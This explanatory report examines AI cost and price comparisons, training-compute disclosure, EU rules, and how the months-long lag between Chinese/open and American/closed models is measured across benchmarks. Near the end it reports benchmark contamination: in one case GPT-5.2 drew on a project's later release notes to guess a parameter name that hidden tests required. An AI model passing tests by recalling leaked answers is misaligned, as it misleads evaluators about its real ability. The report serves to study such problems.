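No standard multiplier can turn the cost of a final run into the cost of a model, because the final run's share of the total varies a lot between companies. If DeepSeek's final runs had been between 9.6% and 22.6% of its research compute, V3's $5.6 million would correspond to a total of $25 million to $58 million, but those percentages describe a year of releases rather than one model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found two developers that published a cost breakdown for a model. IBM spent about $10 million on its small Granite 3 8B: $4 million on processing data, $2 million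 on searching for good training settings, $2 million on the final pretraining run, and $2 million on post-training and its experiments. The American company Writer spent $7 million to $8 million, of which $6 million was compute and about $1.5 million was research and development. The final run was therefore about 20% of the cost at IBM and 80% at Writer.

Whole budgets are worth comparing because a follower can learn from the leader which ideas work and skip many experiments, so its total saving may be larger than its saving on the final run. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs for this reason. MiniMax's share fits that expectation and Z.ai's doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle whether it holds generally. A saving from skipped experiments is evidence about how easy it is to follow, not about how efficient the follower's training methods are.

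### Price per token and cost per solved task

Token prices are public, but even they don't settle which model is cheaper. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). NIST is the standards agency that CAISI belongs to. The two developers charged these prices per million tokens:

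| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input, already stored | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro charges 23% less than GPT-5.4 mini for output and 81% less for repeated input, but more than twice as much for new input. The cost of a task is the sum of each price multiplied by the number of tokens of that kind. If each model read a question of 1,000 tokens and wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning, V4 Pro would cost 7.1 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 9.1 cents. If V4 Pro needed 30,000 tokens of reasoning to reach the same answer, it would cost 10.6 cents, more than GPT-5.4 mini.

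The cost of a long task depends more on the input. Suppose a coding agent reads a million tokens and writes 20,000. If all the input is new, V4 Pro costs $1.81 and GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.84. But agents often resend the same files and instructions, and if 98% of the input is repeated, V4 Pro costs about 12 cents and GPT-5.4 mini about 18 cents.

CAISI's results varied in the same way. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more. All seven comparisons used the same price list, so a company can truthfully advertise a lower price per token while some of its customers pay more for the same work.

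The cost comparison also depends on which models are included. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Excluding the expensive American models that V4 Pro could most easily undercut makes the comparison demanding for DeepSeek, but it is the right comparison for a buyer who wants the cheapest model about as capable as V4 Pro.

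CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. This keeps the comparison fair for each task but leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which customers also pay. If an attempt costs $1 and a model succeeds half the time, each success costs $2 on average. The omission matters most on hard benchmarks. Each model solved about 32% of CAISI's cybersecurity challenges, so the comparison leaves out at least two thirds of them.

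These results also don't show what the models cost to run. CAISI ran V4 Pro itself on cloud chips but calculated the model's cost from DeepSeek's price list, and a developer can set prices well above its costs or close to them. In early 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers.

In an earlier comparison, from September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. The US government has an interest in such results, and the announcement quoted the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI's later finding in DeepSeek's favour is some reassurance that it doesn't report only what suits the government. Both the models and their prices had changed by then, so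 a claim about the cost of use should specify the date as well as the task.

### Who publishes training compute

*AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026) reports that, as of December 2026, the leading companies do not publish the training compute of their latest models, although they already have the numbers and could release them at any time. As a partial exception, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave an upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the company's 2026 models, but this does not show how much compute any particular model used.

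OpenAI has disclosed more about gpt-oss, its open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, for which it reported 2.1 million H100 hours. But *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists no training token count for the model, and without that number nobody can repeat the check that worked for V3.

For most other models, the public has only estimates. Epoch AI's database contains 1,102 notable models, and Our World in Data found that about half of them, including many of the newest leading models, have no compute figure. The highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 300 times V3's.

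Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes three classes of Epoch AI's compute estimates. With 90% confidence, the true value lies within a factor of 3 for the best estimates, 10 for the middle class and 31 for the most speculative. The true value behind a speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore be anywhere from 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷, a range that includes both V3 and GPT-6 Astra and is wider than most claimed efficiency gains.

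When Epoch AI has no details of a model's size, data or hardware, it may infer the compute from the model's benchmark scores. Readers can't then use that estimate to judge how much performance the developer got from its compute, because Epoch AI had to assume how the two are related to make the estimate.

Wan and colleagues' Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, nine of them about compute. The average score on those nine was 26%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral scored zero, and Google, Alibaba, Amazon and xAI scored 11%, or one question each. Meta scored 22% and DeepSeek 44%, the third-highest score. Only IBM and Writer scored 100%, and only they disclosed the compute for both the final training run and the research behind it. The developers whose models used the most compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, disclosed the least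 about it.

DeepSeek got no credit in the index for disclosing the compute used in its final training run, although anyone can calculate that amount for V3 from its published figures. The index covered R1, the company's flagship at the time, and DeepSeek had not yet published R1's GPU hours when the first scores were prepared in summer 2025.

The average score across the 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the questions got harder: 55 were new, and the team made others stricter. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26 overall despite releasing open weights, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model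 Transparency Index* (2025).

### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute used in training, the training time and the energy consumed. Developers must give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request, and those officials must protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter description, which need not include the compute. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training data.

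A developer must also notify the Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the law presumes it poses a "systemic risk". These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

None of this would have settled the argument about DeepSeek. The law doesn't require developers to disclose a training run's financial cost, and any compute figures would have gone to officials, not the public. It also exempts free and open-source models from the documentation duty unless they pose a systemic risk. At 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a model like V3 is at about a third of the threshold, so a developer that released one under a free and open-source licence would normally not have to give the authorities a compute figure.

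## How is a gap of "so many months" measured?

The leading developers keep their training compute secret, but benchmark scores and release dates are public, so outsiders can still estimate a follower's capability lag. In 2026, most estimates for Chinese and open-weight models fell between about four and nine months. That spring, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier, while Epoch AI put the best open-weight models four months behind. The two groups used different tests and different rules for counting the months.

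### Points, percentages and months

Bloomberg Intelligence reports the gap as a percentage. Its analysts put the best Chinese model about 15% behind the best American one early in 2026, 9% behind in May and 3% behind in September, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives the June figure as 6%. The percentages are based on scores from LiveBench, a benchmark with a public ranking. V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), so the difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the leader's score.

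A percentage like this tends to shrink as scores approach 100, whether or not the follower is catching up. Suppose a leader scores 40 and a follower 30, which is 25% less. Later they score 95 and 92, and the gap is only 3%. But the leader's odds of success (the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing) were 1.6 times the follower's at first and are now 1.7 times, so by that measure the follower is slightly further behind. LiveBench scores may be crowded at the top in this way, since V4.1 Flash trailed the leader by 3% but ranked only sixth in the world.

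The percentage also depends on the scale. China Daily cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, two months before Bloomberg Intelligence measured 9%.

Months are easier to compare across tests, but converting a score gap into months requires knowing how fast the leader has been improving:

lag = score gap / leader's yearly gain

If the frontier gains 7 points a year, a follower that is six months behind is 3.5 points short. If the frontier speeds up to 14 points a year, the same six-month gap is 7 points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a speedup almost this large, with the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rising about 90% faster from April 2024. thezvi made the same point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that a Chinese model released in July 2026 was fewer months behind than its predecessors had been, "but the months are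 denser now".

### CAISI's eight months

CAISI adapted a method from exam marking called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Here the students are AI models. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 88% if θ is 2 higher than δ and 12% if θ is 2 lower. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the record of which models solved which tasks. Tasks that only strong models solve get a high δ, and models that solve them get a high θ.

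NIST reports that the fit used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so a domain with many benchmarks doesn't count for more. The method also works when some results are missing. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of its cybersecurity challenges and used the fitted values to estimate the full score.

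The formula has a convenient property. The odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ), so when we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, the difficulty cancels out:

odds ratio = e^(θ₁ − θ₂)

CAISI rescales θ for publication so that every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference is 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. (CAISI's report on V4 Pro rounds the scale to a factor of 3 for every 200 points, which would give 12.5.) Each score has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

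Fourteen times the odds of solving a task is less than fourteen times the chance, and the ratio between the two models' chances shrinks as tasks get easier. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 61% chance. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has 93%, and if V4 Pro has 95%, GPT-5.5 has 99.6%. Two models can therefore look almost equal on an easy benchmark despite a large difference in ability.

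To convert the gap in scores into months, CAISI plotted the leading models' scores against their release dates and fitted straight trend lines by least squares. The lag is the time between the American line passing V4 Pro's level and V4 Pro's release, which is about eight months. GPT-5's release date gives a similar figure. CAISI found that GPT-5 performed about as well as V4 Pro, and OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before DeepSeek released V4 Pro.

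The lag is much steadier than the score gap. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one day before V4 Pro came out. If V4 Pro had come out two days earlier, the best American score in CAISI's results table would have been 999, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. V4 Pro would have trailed by 199 points, a threefold difference in odds instead of a fourteenfold one. The lag would still have been about eight months, because American models would have passed V4 Pro's score of 800 on the same date.

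The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant one, and suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. One good defence of CAISI is that it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. The two charts may also disagree because CAISI's scale has no upper limit, while the Artificial Analysis index stops at 100 and so compresses differences between strong models.

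A more serious limitation is that the formula assigns each model a single ability score. V4 Pro was nearly level with the leading American models in mathematics and much further behind in other areas, so the eight-month gap is an average of quite different lags.

### What counts as a match

Epoch AI arrived at four months by a day-by-day calculation covering 1 January to 28 May 2026:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available on that day.
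2. Find the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it.
3. Count the days since then, and average the result over the whole period.

To decide whether an older leader is "not significantly better" than an open model, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark scores. If the open model beats the leader in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI treats it as having caught up. A model that is probably worse than the leader can therefore count as its equal. When Epoch AI requires the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

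Epoch AI's own score gap supports the longer figure. Open models trailed by an average of 8 ECI points over the period (90% interval: 7 to 11). At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

The size of the gap also depends on when the count starts. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on its release on 18 November. A follower that drew exactly level with GPT-5 on 24 April 2026 would be eight and a half months behind, counting from GPT-5's release. Epoch AI instead counts from the last day on which the leader was no better than the follower. By that method, the follower would be five months behind if Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to score higher than GPT-5. Both figures are correct. The first is the age of the capability, and the second is the time since it stopped being the best available.

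Averaging over days has the opposite effect, because it includes the long waits between releases, when a follower's lag grows. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 became the leading open model in Epoch AI's data on 20 April 2026, and its lag then grew whenever time passed or a closed model moved the frontier beyond it. CAISI, by contrast, tested V4 Pro as soon as it came out, when a follower's lag is smallest.

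Epoch AI also estimates the gap between countries by comparing the best Chinese model with the best American one, treating scores within one ECI point as equal. Since 2023, the Chinese lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. The longest lag was the time Chinese developers took to surpass the original GPT-4, which they did in May 2024.

Seven months is therefore a long-run average that includes that slow start. Over almost the same period, January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI put open-weight models only three months behind. The rule for what counts as a match probably accounts for part of the difference. Meta's Llama models account for another part, because they were open but not Chinese.

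### Starting a clock at each score

*How far behind are open models*, by the team that runs the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, measures the gap on each benchmark separately instead of using a combined index. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model doing so. The team collected about 110 such lags from 17 benchmarks. In the spring of 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

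This is the clearest evidence that the choice of test matters, because the counting rule is the same for both groups. But part of the difference may be an artefact. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the score. The team also had to judge whether each recorded model was the first to cross its threshold, since most benchmarks don't test every model. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the team overruled it in several cases.

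Analysts at SemiAnalysis think no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history, because developers eventually master any popular test and it stops separating good models from better ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history into three eras and uses different benchmarks for each. It sets the best result in an era to 100, averages the scores and measures how long open models took to match an early closed leader.

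- In the era of early scaling, Llama 3.1-405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024.
- In the reasoning era, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview in May 2025, after 8.5 months.
- In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to catch up halves with each era. Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which model marks the start of each one. They date the current era from Opus 4.5 because it was more reliable in use, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests.

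The measured gap between reasoning models also depends heavily on what counts as a match. The WeirdML team puts R1 4.3 months behind o1-preview, because the original R1 crossed several of the same thresholds in January 2025. On the composite used by Cloutier and colleagues, that R1 was still 12.1 points short, so they measure a lag four months longer. Their lag is about twice the WeirdML figure, although both start from the same model on the same day.

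### What each estimate compares

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the gap only in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has more confidence in the short-task result because it has few simulated networks. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

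A model can lag by different amounts on different tests, even within one field and from one organisation. V4 Pro was five months behind the frontier on AISI's short tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier of hacking ability.

Moonshot renewed the argument on 16 July 2026 when it announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) used early benchmark results to calculate a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3. That score put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier. Because releases are irregular, scaling01 also fitted trend lines to each country's leading models, which gave a gap of 6.1 months.

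The same procedure on the Artificial Analysis index gave a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 months using the trend lines. The choice of index therefore affected the result more than the counting method did. scaling01 prefers the ECI because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty, and regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness.

K3's score was also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. At 14 points a year, the top of that interval would shorten the lag by 2.3 months and the bottom would lengthen it by 1.4, so the score is not nearly precise enough to justify quoting the lag to a tenth of a month.

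| Estimate | What it compares | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, reported by NIST | V4 Pro with leading American models | Public and private, five domains | 8 |
| Epoch AI, countries | Best Chinese with best American model, average since 2023 | ECI | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, open weights | Best open model with best of any kind, average for January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
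| *How far behind are open models* | Open with closed models at each score | Public | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open with closed models at each score | Private | 8 to 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with older closed models | Hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Open models with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Four agent benchmarks | 4.8 and 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 with leading American models | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 (6.1 from trend lines) |

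In 2026, the lag between Chinese and American models was similar to the lag between open and closed models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open and the leading American ones were closed. The two lags would differ if a Chinese company kept its best model closed or an American one released the weights of its best model.

The ECI estimates probably understate the gap. Epoch AI acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on the public ones that dominate the index, perhaps because their developers focus more on public tests. The WeirdML team's private results suggest that this could add several months to the gap.

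### Looking backward and looking forward

All the lags in the table are backward-looking. They measure the age of the capability that the follower has now matched. A forward-looking lag is the time a follower will take to match today's leader.

A gap in months can mean how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, or how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. These are equal only if both improve at the same speed. If a follower is 7 points behind a leader that has been gaining 14 points a year, the leader was at the follower's level six months ago. But if the follower gains only 7 points a year, it will need twelve months to reach the leader's current level.

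A backward-looking lag can be measured, but only for levels that a follower has already reached. A forward-looking lag has to be forecast. If a leader makes a sudden jump that takes two years to match, backward-looking estimates won't include that lag until the two years are over. AISI says its estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that it saw in April 2026 from GPT-5.5 and from Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Yet AISI measures the lag mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare before open models acquire the same abilities, and that time is a forward-looking lag.

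Mythos Preview is also the target of scaling01's forecast. Its estimated ECI score is 161, about 5.5 points above K3's. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so at that rate the company would need nearly five more months from July to reach 161. Mythos Preview was already three months old in July, so the total gap is about eight months. The line scaling01 fitted to Moonshot's models reaches 161 on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's release, and the line for Z.ai reaches it on 31 December.

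A line through the best Chinese models from all companies doesn't reach 161 until 7 March 2027, after 11 months, with a 90% band from 8.7 to 14.4 months. These forecasts contradict one another, because if Moonshot reaches 161 in December, after 8.6 months, then China has reached it too. The difference between 8.6 and 11 months is a fair indication of how much a forecast depends on which models the line is fitted to.

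### Release delays

Almost every estimate counts from public release dates, but a model can exist for months before its release. If both sides wait before releasing,

lag between finished models = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the public lag is six months, and the leader waited four months to release its finished model while the follower waited one. The follower then finished its model nine months after the leader finished an equally good one.

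Developers sometimes release a model months after they finish training it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it. They estimate 114 days between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's publicly available model of similar ability. They argue that safety testing doesn't explain why open models have recently caught up faster, since the delay was longer for GPT-4 in 2023.

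The length of a gap depends on the starting date. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, selected organisations got it on 7 April, and Fable 5, which scored about one point lower, came out on 9 June. If Moonshot matches Mythos Preview on 23 December, as scaling01's line predicts, the lag will be ten months from the first date, eight and a half from the second, or six and a half from the third.

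Release delays can also make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. scaling01 suspects that K3 seemed to have caught up partly because American companies were holding back their strongest models while the legal rules for release were unclear. The gap between public models is therefore a lower limit on the follower's distance from the overall frontier, unless the follower is holding back an equally strong model.

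### Figures from late 2026

The most recent measured score gap is Bloomberg Intelligence's 3%, from October. That same month, China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, as saying China was two to three months behind. Zhang gave no method, and also said China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough. That is much longer than fourteen months, the widest gap Epoch AI has found since 2023, so Zhang may have meant something other than benchmark scores.

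Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at 4.4 months in September, using data up to the start of that month. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* explains that Mozilla compared open and closed models by their time horizons, as measured by the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, that the model completes about half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy.

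Individual METR results can give a longer lag. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* noted that METR's latest result for a Chinese model at that time was for a November 2025 version of Kimi K2. That version had about the same time horizon as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older.

In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. This is a forecast, so it doesn't conflict with the small score gap in October.

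A rough calculation suggests that nine months is plausible. GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 on the ECI by September, 10.5 points above K3's preliminary score. At 14 points a year, that is a nine-month gap. Counting from February, when the frontier passed K3's level, gives seven to eight months, because American models had been improving faster than 14 points a year. Both estimates assume that K3 was still the best Chinese model in September. If V4.1 Flash or another newer model scored higher on the ECI, the gap was shorter.

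## Do near-frontier scores mean near-frontier ability?

DeepSeek V4 Pro was released in April 2026. DeepSeek's published scores showed it to be about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's tests showed it to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. NIST made both comparisons in its account of the evaluation, and both can be accurate, because a score only shows how a model did on one set of tasks under one set of conditions. We can conclude that a model has near-frontier ability only if we assume that it would do about as well on other tasks.

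### Where V4 Pro kept up and where it fell behind

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with three leading American models and two Chinese ones on 22 tests. V4 Pro had the best score on three, all in competitive programming or mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified it solved 80.6% of the tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved 80.8%. It was much further behind on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, where it scored 57.9% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6%.

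DeepSeek estimated from the reasoning tests that V4 Pro trailed the frontier by three to six months. On DeepSeek's internal agent tests, the model approached the level of Opus 4.5, which was five months old. DeepSeek's estimate therefore differed from CAISI's by two to five months, less than NIST's comparison suggests.

CAISI's results were as follows:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
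|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, held-out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles, held-out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
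| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by only 6 points on GPQA Diamond, but by 33 on ARC-AGI-2 and 34 on PortBench, the two held-out tests. In PortBench, which CAISI built itself, models rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language.

Part of this contrast comes from saturation, the crowding of scores near a test's maximum. GPT-5.5's advantage in the odds of a correct answer was 2.7-fold on GPQA Diamond and 4.4-fold on ARC-AGI-2. The gap is still larger on ARC-AGI-2, the held-out test, but by much less than when measured in points.

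The tests also differ in more than secrecy, so the results don't establish that V4 Pro's public scores were inflated. Its widest gap, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI made from challenges on a university's training platform and does not count as held-out. V4 Pro came within five points of GPT-5.5 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, none of which appear in DeepSeek's report. The model was nearly level on exam questions but far behind on hacking, unfamiliar puzzles and one of the two software tests.

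CAISI had found much the same pattern in November 2025, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 83.8% on GPQA, close to GPT-5's 86.9%, and beat GPT-5 on SMT 2025 by 93.1% to 91.8%. But on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. A public test can reveal a large gap if it covers something the follower is bad at.

### Did Kimi K3 erase the American lead?

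In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked first in Arena's front-end coding ranking, where people judge the web pages that competing models build. It scored 1,679, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The news site Axios headlined its story *China just erased America's AI lead*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted in Shen 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

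If Arena's scores follow the usual Elo scale, a 48-point lead means people would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's only about 57% of the time. K3's lag behind the frontier should be measured from the release of the first model that was as good as K3. The talk of a lag of weeks had some basis, since K3 outscored Claude Opus 4.8 on several rankings and, as scaling01 points out, Opus 4.8 was only 49 days old. But Opus 4.8 is the newest model that K3 beat, so its age could understate the lag.

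Moonshot AI was more careful than the headlines, acknowledging in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users would notice the difference.

A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the exercise in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models completed it in six and seven of ten. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks, K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

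The two institutes called these results preliminary, and they ran only a few tests. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what the models can do rather than what a customer can get them to do. The small number of tests can't easily explain gaps this wide, but the gaps concern only hacking.

Evaluations of K3's general ability are more mixed. Artificial Analysis (2026) judged it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 scored three points below Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Most of the other figures below come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, which combines Moonshot's own tests with results from outside evaluators.

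| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | 1,679 | 1,631 | 1,618 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 57 | 60 | 59 |
| AA-Briefcase (office work, private) | 1,548 | 1,583 | 1,495 |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5% | 92.6% | 94.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, without tools) | 43.5% | 53.3% | 44.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 58.3% | 66.1% | 62.6% |

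The most important result in K3's favour is that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks. An outside evaluator runs the test and keeps the questions private, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain K3's score.

K3 did less well in two other outside evaluations. The Decoder gives its score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, as about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%. On the held-out ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it scored 60.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026). That was a record for an open-weight model and well above V4 Pro's 46%, but slightly below the 63% that CAISI had measured for Opus 4.6, a model about five months older than K3. (CAISI averages the scores slightly differently, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.)

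K3 beat Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own composite of agent benchmarks, but Cloutier and colleagues at the firm wrote in August that they still preferred Fable for daily work. They said this was because Anthropic had built better products around its model and because benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real work. Only the second reason concerns the model's ability. Their preference is also the opinion of one company that already used Claude, so it is weaker evidence than the results in mathematics and hacking.

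### Contaminated questions and broken tests

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The model may then score well from memory. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped create in 2024 and stopped using in February 2026.

The benchmark contains 500 real problems from 12 public Python projects. The model reads a description of each problem and the code as it was at the time, and has to write a fix. A program then tests the fix with tests the model has not seen. Human programmers solved all these problems years ago, and their fixes and discussions are on the public web.

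To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark for up to 15 turns per task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

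OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Many of the tests failed working fixes because they checked for details missing from the description, such as a particular function name. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included information from the project's later release notes, which it used to work out a parameter name that the tests required.

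The audit found flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score above roughly 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%. V4 Pro's 80.6% was close to both the record and this ceiling, so its near-tie with Opus 4.6 is weak evidence that the two were equally good at programming.

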